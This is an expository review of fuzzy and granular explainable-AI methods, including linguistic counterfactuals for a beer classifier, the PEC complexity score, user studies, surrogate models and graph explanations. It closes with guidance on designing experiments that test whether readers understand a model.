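1. Cut the fuzzy set at some height between 0 and 1, which gives the interval of values that belong to it at least to that degree.
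2. Cut the brewers' terms at the same height and find the one whose interval has the highest Jaccard index with the rule's interval.
3. Repeat this at 101 heights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.
4. Use the term that wins at the most heights.

The FURIA rule that fully accepts colours up to 4 and rejects those above 6 has the interval [0, 5] at height 0.5. The interval's Jaccard index is 3/5 = 0.60 with "pale" and 2/7.5 = 0.27 with "straw". The program also compares the interval with combinations of neighbouring terms. "Pale or straw" scores 5/7.5 = 0.67, the best match at this height, even though it includes colours between 6 and 7.5, which the rule rejects completely.

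A term's confidence score is the share of heights at which it wins. In an example from Stepin and colleagues, three terms win at 30, 20 and 51 of the 101 heights, so the third goes into the sentence with a score of 51/101 = 0.505. A reader sees the same word whether it won at 51 heights or all 101. A term needs only more wins than any other, so with five candidates, 21 wins out of 101 can be enough.

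An earlier version of the method used one height chosen by hand, so the wording depended on that choice. Stepin, Alonso and colleagues, in *Generation and Evaluation of Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Trees*, illustrate the method with a feature that runs from 10 to 50, where "low" covers 10 to 30 and "high" covers 30 to 50. A condition that accepts values up to 20 has a Jaccard index of 0.5 with "low" and 0 with "high", so it becomes "low". Someone who knows what "low" means would wrongly expect the condition to accept 25. Voting over 101 heights protects against choosing a word that is the best match at only one height, but it can't help when the closest word covers a much wider range than the rule.

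### Choosing which rule to mention

A style may have several rules, and a useful counterfactual explanation should require as little change as possible. The program therefore compares the beer with each rule, term by term. Suppose, for example, that there are three terms for colour and two for strength, and that two rules lead to "porter". A 1 in the last two columns means that the rule uses the term.

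| Term | Beer's degree | Degree rounded to 0 or 1 | Amber and low strength | Black and low strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Amber | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Low strength | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High strength | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The XOR method, named after the "exclusive or" operation on bits, compares the rounded degrees with each rule and divides the number of differences by the number of terms to get a distance. Both rules differ from the beer in two of the five rows, so both have a distance of 0.4. The program then picks one at random, so the owner of an almost amber beer may read that she needs a black one.

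The EUC method uses the unrounded degrees and the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The distance is 0.79 to the amber rule and 1.23 to the black one, so the method picks amber. The amber rule is closer only because "pale" and "amber" overlap. If the beer were pale to degree 1 and amber to degree 0, the two rules would tie under EUC as well, because neither formula accounts for the order of the colours.

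The two methods usually produce the same sentence. Stepin's group compared them on 2,583 counterfactual explanations, and the wording differed in 334 cases (13%).

### An exact value in place of a word

The third method, GEN, is a genetic algorithm that doesn't use the rules' wording. It searches for a modified beer that the classifier assigns to the other style and that differs as little as possible from the original. The search starts with the original beer and 29 random ones. In each round, it favours the better candidates, mixes their values and occasionally replaces a value at random. It stops after 1,000 rounds, or sooner if the best candidate stops improving. The program then describes the change in each feature and puts the new value in brackets. It adds "slightly" if the change is at most 5% of the feature's range and omits changes below 0.9%.

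An explanation can say "if colour were pale" or "if colour were 2.8". Someone who knows the brewers' terms can easily remember "pale" and learns that a range of colours, roughly 0 to 3, should work, but the rule behind the word might stop at 2 or continue to 4. The number 2.8 identifies one beer that the classifier does assign to the other style, provided the sentence omits no small changes. However, it means little to someone who doesn't know the scale, and it doesn't show whether 2.5 or 3.5 would also work.

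One of the beers in the surveys shows how much this can matter. It has a colour of 5 and a bitterness of 34, and the classifier calls it a pilsner. The three methods give these conditions for "lager":

| Method | Colour | Bitterness |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | amber | low, low-medium or medium-high |
| EUC | straw or amber | low, low-medium or medium-high |
| GEN | slightly darker (6.500) | not mentioned |

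By the brewers' definitions, a colour of 5 is straw and a bitterness of 34 is medium-high. The beer already meets every condition in the EUC explanation, yet the classifier classifies it as a pilsner. According to GEN, the same beer with a colour of 6.5 is a lager, and 6.5 is also straw. The boundary between the two styles falls within the "straw" range, so no combination of the brewers' colour words can describe it. The XOR explanation avoids the contradiction but requires a colour of at least 7.5, a larger change than necessary.

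Something similar happens with a pale Blanche. Under XOR, it would be a porter if its colour were brown, which starts at 19. GEN finds a porter with a slightly lower strength and a colour of 16.001, which brewers would call amber. Stepin's group expect the worded explanations to be highly valid because they follow the classifier's rules. The rules may be highly valid, but replacing their fuzzy sets with words can change which beers they describe. GEN's random search, for its part, may miss a smaller change that would also work.

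### A formula for complexity

To estimate how complex readers will find an explanation, Stepin's group propose a score called perceived explanation complexity (PEC). It combines the length of the sentence with the share of the available terms that the sentence uses:

PEC = λ × min(n, 150)/150 + (1 − λ) × (1/F) × Σ (tᵢ/Tᵢ).

Here n is the number of characters, F is the number of features in the data, tᵢ is the number of terms in the sentence for feature i, and Tᵢ is the number of terms available for it. The weight λ is 0.5, and sentences longer than 150 characters count as 150.

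Take a Belgian strong ale that the user would like to compare with a stout. The XOR explanation is "Beer style would be Stout if color were black." It has 46 characters and uses one of the five colour terms, so

PEC = 0.5 × 46/150 + 0.5 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 0.187.

The EUC explanation also asks for a black colour, but adds that bitterness should be low or low-medium and strength standard, high or very high. It has 130 characters, so

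PEC = 0.5 × 130/150 + 0.5 × 1/3 × (2/4 + 1/5 + 3/4) = 0.675.

The GEN version, which gives new values for colour and strength, scores 0.383. This method's available terms are words such as "darker" and "slightly darker", and a value such as 30.501 adds only a few characters. The formula does not account for whether a reader understands what 30.501 means.

PEC can also help a designer choose between equivalent wordings. "Not black" is shorter than "pale or straw or amber or brown" and covers the same colours. Stepin's group suggest counting the negation either as four terms, because it stands for four colours, or as two, because a reader only needs to think of "black" and "lighter than black".

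### Two surveys about the wording

The first survey had 18 participants, of whom 15 were men and 10 had doctorates. Twelve listed explainable AI among their areas of expertise, and nine listed fuzzy logic. Each participant saw five beers, with three counterfactual explanations for each beer, one from each method. The screen also showed the factual explanation and a plot of the beer's three values. Participants rated every counterfactual explanation from 1 to 7 on five aspects, so each person gave 75 ratings. Most participants found the questionnaire long.

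The aspects come from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation. Informativeness is how complete the explanation seems, and trustworthiness is how credible it seems. Accuracy is how precisely it seems to describe beers of the other style. Relevance is how well its details seem to fit the smallest necessary change, and readability covers grammar and ease of reading. The table gives each aspect's average rating and its rank correlation with PEC. The correlation is 1 if ranking the explanations by rating and by PEC gives the same order, and −1 if the orders are opposite.

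| Aspect | XOR | EUC | GEN | Correlation with PEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 4.64 | 5.09 | 4.94 | 0.545 (p = 0.036) |
| Trustworthiness | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.87 | −0.300 (p = 0.278) |
| Accuracy | 4.56 | 4.51 | 5.02 | 0.070 (p = 0.804) |
| Relevance | 4.76 | 4.21 | 5.10 | −0.688 (p = 0.005) |
| Readability | 5.70 | 4.21 | 5.67 | −0.871 (p < 0.001) |

More complex explanations therefore seemed more informative but less relevant and less readable. Complexity had no clear link to trustworthiness or accuracy. Stepin and colleagues suggest using EUC for high-stakes decisions, where completeness matters most, and XOR or GEN for lay users.

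The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each uses the average ratings of just 15 explanations, and the five from EUC are among the six most complex, so a correlation could reflect some other feature of EUC that readers disliked. Recalculating from the published averages for only the XOR and GEN explanations gives a correlation with complexity of −0.64 for readability and 0.40 for informativeness, but only −0.07 for relevance.

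*Argumentative Conversational Agents for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on the same surveys, concludes that PEC can replace human ratings of informativeness, relevance and readability, at least for this audience. PEC could plausibly serve as a rough guide to readability, but a designer would learn very little from it about which of two XOR explanations is more relevant.

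Stepin's group also split the results by type of beer. For the two beers whose styles the classifier often confuses, barleywine and IPA, more complex explanations seemed less trustworthy (−0.87, p = 0.024). This correlation rests on six explanations and is one of 15 the group tested, so it could easily be a coincidence.

The second survey used the same beers and explanations but was much shorter. Sixty people took part, 20 for each method, and rated only trustworthiness and satisfaction on a five-point scale. Of the 57 who gave their background, 33 had doctorates.

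| Aspect | XOR | EUC | GEN | Correlation with PEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 3.38 | 3.12 | 3.35 | 0.070 (p = 0.803) |
| Satisfaction | 3.10 | 2.86 | 3.22 | −0.081 (p = 0.775) |

The largest gap between methods was 0.36 points, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2. The paper reports no test of whether the methods differ. PEC didn't predict either rating.

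The choice of beers also limits what the surveys can establish. Stepin's group started with 400 and removed 3 that the classifier couldn't classify, 20 that it misclassified and 8 with a wrong factual explanation. (That leaves 377 correct classifications, or 94.25%, slightly below the paper's stated accuracy of 95.5%.) From the remaining beers, they picked five as illustrations, all with different explanations from XOR and EUC. The surveys therefore cover only the unusual cases in which the two methods disagree, and none in which the classifier is wrong.

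Most importantly, both surveys measured how good the explanations seemed, which is close to perceived understanding, and didn't test what participants could do with them. In the pilsner example, participants rated the less useful explanation as more informative. The EUC explanation gave conditions the beer already met, so a brewer who relied on it would leave the beer as it was and still have a pilsner. The GEN explanation identified the change that would turn the beer into a lager. For informativeness, the EUC explanation averaged 4.83 and the GEN explanation 4.33. Their accuracy scores were almost level, at 4.17 and 4.28.

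### Spotting a fuzzy tree's mistakes

In the 2024 study *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations*, Fernández, Gámez and colleagues included the kind of case that the surveys left out. They asked 26 researchers, all with a background in fuzzy systems and 77% with doctorates, to judge whether a fuzzy decision tree had classified a beer correctly. Each case had a right answer, so the task measured the researchers' ability to judge the tree's decisions.

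The tree adds up the votes of all the rules that fire, so one decision can rest on several rules, and the program merges them into one sentence. Suppose one rule supports "stout" for brown beers of standard strength, and another supports it for black beers of session strength (the weakest category). The merged explanation is that the beer is a stout because it has a "Brown/Black color and a Session/Standard Strength". A brown beer of session strength fits this sentence but neither rule, and the study's own summary of typical porters includes such beers.

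All participants saw the beer's values, a diagram of the tree with the active branches highlighted, and a summary of each style (for example, stouts are usually brown or black and of standard strength). The program generated these summaries from a separate set of beers, keeping the terms that contributed most to each style's rules. A random half of the participants got only the merged explanation. The other half got a version that also compared it with the summary of the predicted style, adding, for example, that session strength is unusual for a stout.

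Each participant judged whether the tree's classifications of four beers were correct, doubtful or incorrect. The tree was right about two and wrong about two, and each pair had one clear-cut decision and one close one. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people, with 13 in each group.

| Tree's decision | Merged explanation only: correct / doubtful / incorrect | With comparison: correct / doubtful / incorrect |
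|---|---|---|
| Right, clear-cut | 13 / 0 / 0 | 12 / 1 / 0 |
| Right, close | 7 / 4 / 2 | 8 / 3 / 2 |
| Wrong, clear-cut | 8 / 4 / 1 | 8 / 3 / 2 |
| Wrong, close | 8 / 4 / 1 | 8 / 2 / 3 |

Fernández and colleagues conclude that the comparison helps people detect errors. The group that had it judged the wrong decisions "incorrect" five times, and the other group did so twice. But this gap is small, and the paper reports no significance test. The groups differed most on the close wrong decision, where three people with the comparison and one without it spotted the error. If the comparison had no effect, random assignment would split four people at least this unevenly about 59% of the time.

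Neither group did well. In both groups, eight of the 13 participants (62%) accepted each wrong decision as correct. If "doubtful" counts as a miss, the group with the comparison gave the right verdict 25 times out of 52, and the other group 22 times. A group that answered "correct" for every beer would have scored 26. Participants with the comparison also took longer on the close wrong decision, averaging 1 minute 22 seconds, compared with 29 seconds in the other group.

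The participants may still have understood the tree. When a tree gives a wrong answer with high confidence, a faithful explanation gives plausible reasons for that answer, and the beer may look like a typical example of the wrong style. Experts in fuzzy systems may also know little about beer. But the result does show that people may miss an error even when they can read the reasons for a decision and see the whole tree. In the only opinion question, 17 of the 26 participants agreed that the information had been useful for the task.

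### Other tests with readers

Most other studies of fuzzy explanations also record opinions. Stepin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Baaj and Poli in which explanations worded in linguistic terms seemed satisfactory and convincing but too repetitive for a general audience. The survey of 25 practitioners in *Interpretability and complexity of design in the creation of fuzzy logic systems* covered the design of whole systems, and even these experts' answers varied widely.

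More recently, Kaczmarek-Majer, Daňková and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate Fuzzy Linguistic Summaries and Fuzzy Association Rules?*, describe the sound of patients' voices in fuzzy terms and relate it to their mental state in bipolar disorder and depression. A linguistic summary might read "in most recordings from depressive episodes, loudness is low", while an association rule links terms that tend to occur together. In the pilot study, 75% of respondents agreed that the interpretations addressed important aspects of the clinical problem, and 91.7% agreed that additional interpretations would help psychiatrists in daily care. These percentages would be consistent with a panel of 12 people, or a multiple of 12. Respondents were more critical of how clear the interpretations were and how well the evidence supported them. These results are opinions about usefulness and do not measure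 respondents' ability to understand or use the interpretations.

In *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues (2023) let users question a rule-based classifier in a dialogue. They recorded what users asked for, which is a measure of behaviour rather than opinion or ability. Users often requested an alternative explanation. One counterfactual explanation per style may therefore be too few, although a user might ask for another either because she didn't understand the first or because she understood it but couldn't act on it.

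Performance tests are also scarce outside fuzzy modelling. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 review which found that only one in three papers on counterfactual explanations includes any evaluation with users. Suffian's group measured how people performed with two explanation methods that don't depend on fuzzy rules. Players in a game chose plants to improve an alien creature's health, and some received counterfactual explanations of how their earlier choices could have turned out better. Seventy players finished, including 24 in a control group without explanations. One of the two methods improved players' results, satisfaction and trust. A similar game with fuzzy explanations could test whether a player who reads "if colour were pale" chooses a value that changes the model's answer.

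## Explaining a trained black-box model with granules

The beer explanations in the previous section came from classifiers that already contained fuzzy rules. A bank's neural network, for example, has no such rules, and the bank may not want to replace it. An analyst can still feed the network inputs and record its outputs. The usual approach is to train a second, readable model, called a surrogate model, to imitate the network.

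### Imitating the model

With granules, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect or generate a sample of inputs.
2. Run the black box on each input and record its output.
3. Divide the inputs into granules, such as intervals, fuzzy sets or balls.
4. Fit a surrogate that predicts the recorded outputs from the granules.
5. Measure how often the two models agree, preferably on inputs that played no part in step 4.

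Because of step 2, the surrogate learns the network's answers, including its mistakes. A global surrogate covers the whole range of inputs, while a local one covers only inputs near a single case. *ReasonX* (2026) offers both. For a global surrogate, the analyst trains a small decision tree on the labels a neural network predicts for the data. For a local one, she trains the tree on cases generated near the one she wants to explain, and the resulting rules are valid only for that case.

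Agreement is easy to misread when one output is rare. Suppose the bank's network approves 900 of 1,000 loan applications and refuses 100, and a surrogate made of interval rules gives these answers:

| | Surrogate approves | Surrogate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Network approves (900) | 880 | 20 |
| Network refuses (100) | 60 | 40 |

The surrogate and the network agree on 920 applications, or 92%, but a surrogate that approved everybody would reach 90%. The surrogate matches 97.8% of the network's approvals and only 40% of its refusals. The 100 applicants whom the network refused are the most likely to ask for an explanation, and for 60 of them the surrogate's rules predict approval. An analyst should therefore report agreement separately for each output.

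Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the two models use the same features. If poorer applicants in the sample all live in the same districts, rules about income can reproduce the decisions of a network that uses only postcodes. The two models would disagree when a rich person applied from a poor district.

C-LORE-F, a local method, shows a similar gap in real results. *Contextualized LORE for Fuzzy Attributes* (Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues, 2021) uses it to explain fuzzy random forests, which have too many trees for a person to read. The method generates neighbours of a case by changing one feature at a time, and it uses the fuzzy sets to decide how far to change it. In the paper's example, a value of 22 lies in a zone from 20 to 25, so its neighbours are the midpoints of the adjoining zones, 17.5 and 32.5. The method doesn't lower a person's age, because no one can act on advice to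 become younger. It then fits an ordinary decision tree to the neighbours and extracts factual and counterfactual rules from it.

On data about credit, income and diabetic eye disease, the tree agreed with the forest on every case it was explaining. On the counterfactual cases, where the tree predicted a different outcome, the forest agreed only 58% of the time, so an applicant who made the suggested change would often have got the same answer as before. Two earlier versions of the method did worse, at 43% and 47%. Maaroof and colleagues computed all their measures without testing the explanations on readers. A successor from the same group, *Multi-Class Fuzzy-LORE* (2023), lists poor counterfactuals among C-LORE-F's limitations and replaces the ordinary tree with a fuzzy one.

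### Building a network around named concepts

A surrogate can only use the features it receives, and these may mean little to the people who need the explanation. Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi (2022), in *Concept-wise granular computing for explainable artificial intelligence*, instead use four concepts that experts chose. Their data come from more than 650 tests of different papers and settings, recorded by a manufacturer of tissue-making machines. The task is to predict whether the product's bulk will be low, medium or high. The experts expected product type (household towel or bathroom roll) and the number of layers to matter most, and two measures of how the paper stretches and resists pulling to matter less.

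This method trains a new network instead of explaining an existing one. Alfeo and colleagues argue that information about a concept may be spread throughout an ordinary network, so they train theirs to keep it in a known place. For each concept, a small network turns all the features of a test into five numbers. Training pulls together tests that share a value of the concept and pushes the others apart. The resulting clusters, such as one of two-layer products, are the granules. A final network predicts the bulk from all 20 numbers.

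To measure a concept's importance, the program hides concepts by shuffling their numbers between tests. It tries all 16 combinations of hidden and visible concepts and compares each combination's accuracy with the accuracy of others that have the same number of visible concepts. A concept's score is the average of these comparisons over the combinations in which it is visible. The baseline is a network that passes on only ten numbers, the estimated probabilities of each value of each concept.

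| Concept | Experts' expectation | Score in new network | Score in baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of product | major | 58.0 | 61.5 |
| Number of layers | major | 55.7 | 74.9 |
| Dry stretch ratio | minor | 54.7 | 47.4 |
| Lateral stretch | minor | 52.7 | 40.7 |

The new network was right 78.19% of the time and the baseline 70.97%. Some of this lead may come from passing on twice as many numbers. With three numbers per concept instead of five, the new network scored 72.97% in a preliminary test. Alfeo and colleagues also didn't compare it with an ordinary network that ignores the concepts, so the tissue data don't show whether using concepts reduces accuracy. Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in a different field. *Using contrastive learning to inject domain-knowledge into neural networks for recognizing emotions* reports that a brain-signal network organised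 around concepts performed at least as well as one trained only to recognise emotions.

Both networks in the table rank the two major concepts above the two minor ones. That is weak evidence, because a random ranking would do so one time in six. In the new network, only one point separates the groups, compared with 14 in the baseline. As Alfeo and colleagues explain, the gap is small because each set of five numbers comes from all the features, so the set for "type of product" also carries other information about the test. With only one concept visible, the new network's median accuracy was still 65%, while the baseline's was 45%. The score therefore measures how much the network needs the five numbers labelled "type of product", but an engineer will probably read it as how much the network needs to know the type of product.

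Agreement with the experts also does not show that the scores match the model. The experts predicted what ought to matter for bulk. If a network had learned to rely on a concept they considered minor, a correct explanation would have contradicted them. No engineers took part in a test of whether the scores help.

When a network is already trained, an analyst has to look for concepts inside it. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) does this for image classifiers. The user lists concepts at one or more levels of detail, such as objects, parts and colours. A program then finds the combination, such as "(cat and white) or dog", whose regions in a set of images best overlap the regions where a neuron is active. For 512 neurons in one network, the average overlap on the Jaccard index was 0.21 for the weakest range of activity and 0.08 for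 the strongest, so even the best short formula describes a neuron only loosely. In this study, people also rated how well the explanations fitted the images.

### Fuzzy rules for text embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network produces for a text, and similar texts get similar numbers. CLIP, a widely used network trained on images and their captions, produces 512 numbers for each text, and no single number has an obvious meaning. Fumanal-Idocin, Jamalifard and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules*, try to describe groups of texts instead. They sort the embeddings into three or four clusters with k-means, which works like the 2-means splitting of granular balls but with more centres. They also score the original texts for positivity, negativity, subjectivity and polarity. They then use a genetic search to look for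 fuzzy rules that predict the cluster from the scores, such as "if positivity is high and subjectivity is low, then cluster 2".

The first data set has 51 comments by 33 stroke patients about their rehabilitation exercises. Over 30 runs, the rule sets put between 64% and 70% of comments in the right cluster, depending on the version, and had four to six rules on average. The best rule set reached 81%, but none of its rules lead to cluster 4, so it misplaces every comment in that cluster, much as the loan surrogate misses most refusals. The paper doesn't describe holding back any comments for testing, and with so few comments the rules could easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

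The second data set, 50,000 film reviews, went much worse. The rules were right 36% of the time, with a Matthews correlation of 0.09 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). Gradient boosting, a much more flexible method, reached only 40% and 0.10, so the rules were not the main problem. Where CLIP places a review has little to do with how positive or subjective it is. Fumanal-Idocin's group next picked one review at random and explained only the 1,000 reviews closest to it. Average accuracy rose to between 44% and 47% in the paper's table, though the text gives 49% for the best version. Guessing at random among the three clusters would be right a third of the time. Always naming the largest cluster would do better unless all three were the same size, but the paper doesn't give the sizes.

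The researchers conclude that the approach works when the texts are about similar things, and that more features would help. But a better score wouldn't prove that CLIP responds to sentiment. Suppose patients dislike their wearable sensors and like their online classes. CLIP might separate the comments by topic, and rules about negativity would still predict the clusters. One could test this by rewriting a comment to be more positive about the same sensor and checking whether its embedding moves to another cluster. The researchers didn't run such a test, or ask doctors or anyone else to use the rules.

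### Granular balls for graphs

A graph neural network classifies things made of connected parts. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges, and the network might predict whether the molecule causes mutations. Many explanation methods remove one edge at a time and measure how much the prediction changes. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can miss the joint effects of edges. For example, the two bonds in a nitro group (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms) may influence the prediction far more together than separately.

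Their program, SeeExplainer, therefore groups the nodes into balls first. Each ball is a set of neighbouring nodes and has no radius, unlike the balls that group cases by distance. If the graph has n nodes, the program takes the √n nodes with the most edges as centres (about four for a molecule of 18 atoms) and assigns every other node to a nearby centre. It then checks whether to split each ball in two. The quality of a ball is its number of edges divided by its number of nodes, and the program splits the ball if the two parts have a higher total quality than the whole.

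| Ball | Quality of whole | Total quality of parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group (3 atoms, 2 bonds) | 0.67 | 0.50 + 0 = 0.50 | keep |
| Chain of 4 atoms, cut in the middle | 0.75 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | split |
| Ring of 6 atoms, cut in half | 1.00 | 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.33 | split |

The formula keeps the nitro group together, as intended, but breaks up a ring of six carbon atoms, which chemists treat as a unit just as readily.

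Next, the program removes each ball and each edge between balls, one at a time, and records how far the network's score for the true class falls. The explanation consists of the balls and edges whose removal lowers the score by more than removing a single edge does on average.

Chen and colleagues judge an explanation by its fidelity. Let f be the network's score for the true class, G the whole graph, S the explanation and G∖S what remains without it. Fidelity is the drop from removing S minus the drop from keeping only S:

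[f(G) − f(G∖S)] − [f(G) − f(S)] = f(S) − f(G∖S).

If the network scores the explanation alone at 0.90 and the rest at 0.25, for example, fidelity is 65%. The experiments compared SeeExplainer with six rival methods on ten data sets of molecules, proteins and film actors, using two types of network. SeeExplainer had the highest fidelity in all 20 combinations of data set and network. Averaged over the data sets, it scored 68.9% for one type of network and 66.5% for the other, while Eig-Search, the strongest rival on average, scored 39.6% and 43.9%. SeeExplainer's smallest lead was 55.3% to 54.4%, on a set of drug-like compounds.

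These comparisons may be unfair because larger explanations tend to score higher on fidelity. An explanation that includes the whole graph leaves nothing outside it, so it scores high whenever the network is confident. Researchers usually deal with this by fixing the sparsity, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out. Chen's group averaged results over sparsity settings from 0.5 to 0.9. But SeeExplainer chooses its own size, and its fidelity was nearly identical at every setting, which they present as stability. It also means that nobody held its explanations to the same size as the other methods', and the paper doesn't say how large they were. The threshold could well let in many edges, since it compares a ball that may contain several edges with the effect of one average edge.

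The same doubt affects the evidence that edges work together. On a standard set of molecules, fidelity fell from 64.2% to 16.1% without the edges between balls and to 11.5% without the balls. Chen and colleagues point out that the first figure is higher than the other two combined. That fits their theory, but each reduced version is also a smaller and more fragmented piece of the molecule, and a network trained on whole molecules may respond to fragments unpredictably.

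Fidelity reached 69.2% even on a set of enzymes where the network classified only about 40% of test cases correctly.

### The charge of quasi-explanation

Kovalerchuk and colleagues, who called the weights of a linear model a quasi-explanation, say the same of many explanations that people add to a finished model. They give two reasons. The first is that talk of hidden layers may satisfy a data scientist but is foreign to a radiologist. The second is that one black box is being used to explain another. In their example, a network recognises a boat and highlights the pixels that influenced it most. A viewer can see that the pixels form a mast only because she already knows what a mast is, since the highlighted picture doesn't contain that concept.

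Their other reason is that a surrogate can be wrong about the model. If an analyst fits a decision tree to a sample of a network's inputs and outputs, and a new case resembles nothing in the sample, the tree's explanation may be unrelated to what the network does. Even so, they accept explaining one black box with another as a first step and don't want researchers to stop developing such methods.

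Defenders of surrogates can reply that an approximation is useful if someone has measured how good it is. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) takes this position, arguing that a surrogate similar enough to the black box can be interpreted in its place. How similar is enough depends on the use. The loan surrogate would give a manager a fair idea of who gets approved, but it would be a poor basis for a letter to a refused applicant. The problem of unfamiliar cases also has a partial remedy. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026), the surrogate consists of boxes, each giving intervals for the features that seem to matter. When a new case falls in no box, the program registers a failure and updates the surrogate, so the user doesn't get an explanation based on unrelated cases. The surrogate and the black box can still differ on a case inside a box.

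This reply addresses faithfulness but not the objection about language. Even with 99% agreement, a doctor would not know what "cluster 2" is. Familiar words aren't enough either, since most participants in the study by Fernández and colleagues accepted a tree's mistakes when the explanation used ordinary terms for beer.

Of the three main methods, concept-wise computing best answers the objection about language, because paper engineers already talk about product types and layers. It also avoids the usual weakness of surrogates, because its scores come from the network that makes the predictions. It can still be criticized as unfaithful, because the numbers behind each concept contain more information than the concept's name suggests.

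The fuzzy rules for embeddings are the most open to criticism. Their conditions are in plain words, but each rule's conclusion is a numbered cluster that someone still has to interpret. The rules for film reviews also agree with the clusters too rarely to replace them. The rules for patients' comments agree more often, but not often enough to rely on for a single comment.

SeeExplainer needs no surrogate either, and it tests each part of the graph on the network itself. That answers Kovalerchuk and colleagues' point about unsampled cases, however size affects the fidelity scores. Like the picture of the boat, its output doesn't put the explanation into words. It is a drawing of a molecule with some bonds in bold, and a chemist has to recognise the nitro group herself. She might then be able to predict how the network would classify the molecule without that group. Chen and colleagues compared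 such drawings with Eig-Search's themselves and didn't recruit chemists to try making these predictions.

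## Designing an experiment that measures understanding

Few of the explanation methods described so far have faced a test of what readers can do with them. To run one, a researcher has to settle which claim to test, what to ask, which groups to compare and how many people to recruit. As an example, take a bank that wants to know whether people understand this small fuzzy model for loans:

- If income is high, then approve.
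- If income is low, then refuse.
- If debt is high, then refuse.

Debt means the share of income that goes on repayments. "High income" rises from degree 0 at $20,000 a year to degree 1 at $40,000, while "low income" falls from 1 to 0 over the same range. "High debt" rises from 0 at 20% of income to 1 at 60%. The model follows the strongest rule and refuses the applicant in a tie. An applicant who earns $36,000 and spends 44% of it on repayments has "high income" to degree 0.8 and "high debt" to degree 0.6, so the model approves her.

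### Matching the test to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide tests into three levels:

- Computed scores (functionally grounded evaluation) involve no people. The bank might count its rules or measure how closely an explanation matches the model.
- Simplified tasks (human-grounded evaluation) usually involve lay people. The bank might pay 200 people online to predict what the model will do with invented applicants.
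- Real tasks (application-grounded evaluation) involve the people who will use the explanations. Loan officers might decide on real applications, or on a shortened version of them.

A computed score supports a claim about the explanation itself, and supports one about readers only if earlier experiments have shown that people better understand explanations with better scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such scores most appropriate once that evidence exists, but also accept them when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

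Simplified tasks are cheap and suit general questions, such as which explanations people can follow under time pressure. Real tasks cost more but give direct evidence of whether an explanation helps in its intended use. When experiments use real tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the explanation's benefit with that of one written by a person, which is a demanding standard.

The level the bank needs depends on what it claims. If the bank claims that loan officers will make fewer bad loans, it has to watch loan officers lend. If it claims that applicants can tell what would change a decision, an online test may be enough, because most applicants are lay people, like the people taking the test.

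### Six tasks, and how to pass them without understanding

The table gives a sample question for each common task, with the right answer in brackets.

| Task | Sample question | How to succeed without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | An applicant earns $36,000 and spends 44% of it on debt. What will the model decide? (Approve) | Guess, or give the usual answer |
| Counterfactual simulation | The model approves her. What will it decide if her debt rises to 55%? (Refuse) | Assume that any change in a question matters |
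| Stating the rule | When does the model refuse people who earn $36,000? (When debt is 52% or more) | Repeat "when debt is high" |
| Choosing a model | Three models approve the same five people. One relies on income and debt, one on income and the day of the week, and one on the day alone. Which will do best on new applicants? (The one with income and debt) | Know that the day is irrelevant |
| Spotting errors | The model approves someone who earns $45,000 and spends 55% of it on debt. Will she repay? (No) | Know about lending, or distrust every decision |
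| Rating | How well do you understand the model, from 1 to 7? (No right answer) | Give any number |

In counterfactual simulation, about half of the changes should leave the output unchanged. For example, if the applicant's debt rises only to 50%, the model still approves her. A participant who thinks "more debt, so refuse" will get this wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a version in which people see the output and say what has to change to get a different one. This version should ask for the smallest change, since anyone could guess that a debt of 100% leads to refusal.

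Participants' statements of the rule are harder to score. One fair method is to apply each participant's rule to new applicants and count how often the result matches the model's. If a participant writes "when debt is high", the researcher can't apply the rule until the participant says where "high" begins.

*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 participants to choose between three image classifiers. Participants saw five images on which the classifiers gave identical answers with different explanations, and had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. The true accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. Having participants predict the classifiers' answers would have been a poor test of the explanations, because people can usually recognise what a photograph shows without one.

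Guessing gives the right answer a third of the time. With LIME, one of the four explanation methods, the control group and the group that could question a general-purpose chatbot both started at 36%. The control group scored 32% after 15 minutes of rereading, while the chatbot group scored 44%. Each of these figures comes from only five people, but across all four methods the change differed significantly between groups. Zhang and colleagues chose images on which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible explanations. The task therefore measures whether people can use a clue about accuracy when the explanations contain one, and can't show how often real explanations do.

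For error spotting, the researcher should report both how many errors people catch and how many good decisions they reject, because someone who distrusts everything catches every error.

Ratings and forced choices between two explanations both measure perceived understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard the forced choice as a basic check that an explanation looks reasonable. If the bank wants to know which explanation customers like, it should ask after the scored questions and report the answers separately.

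### Comparison groups and test cases

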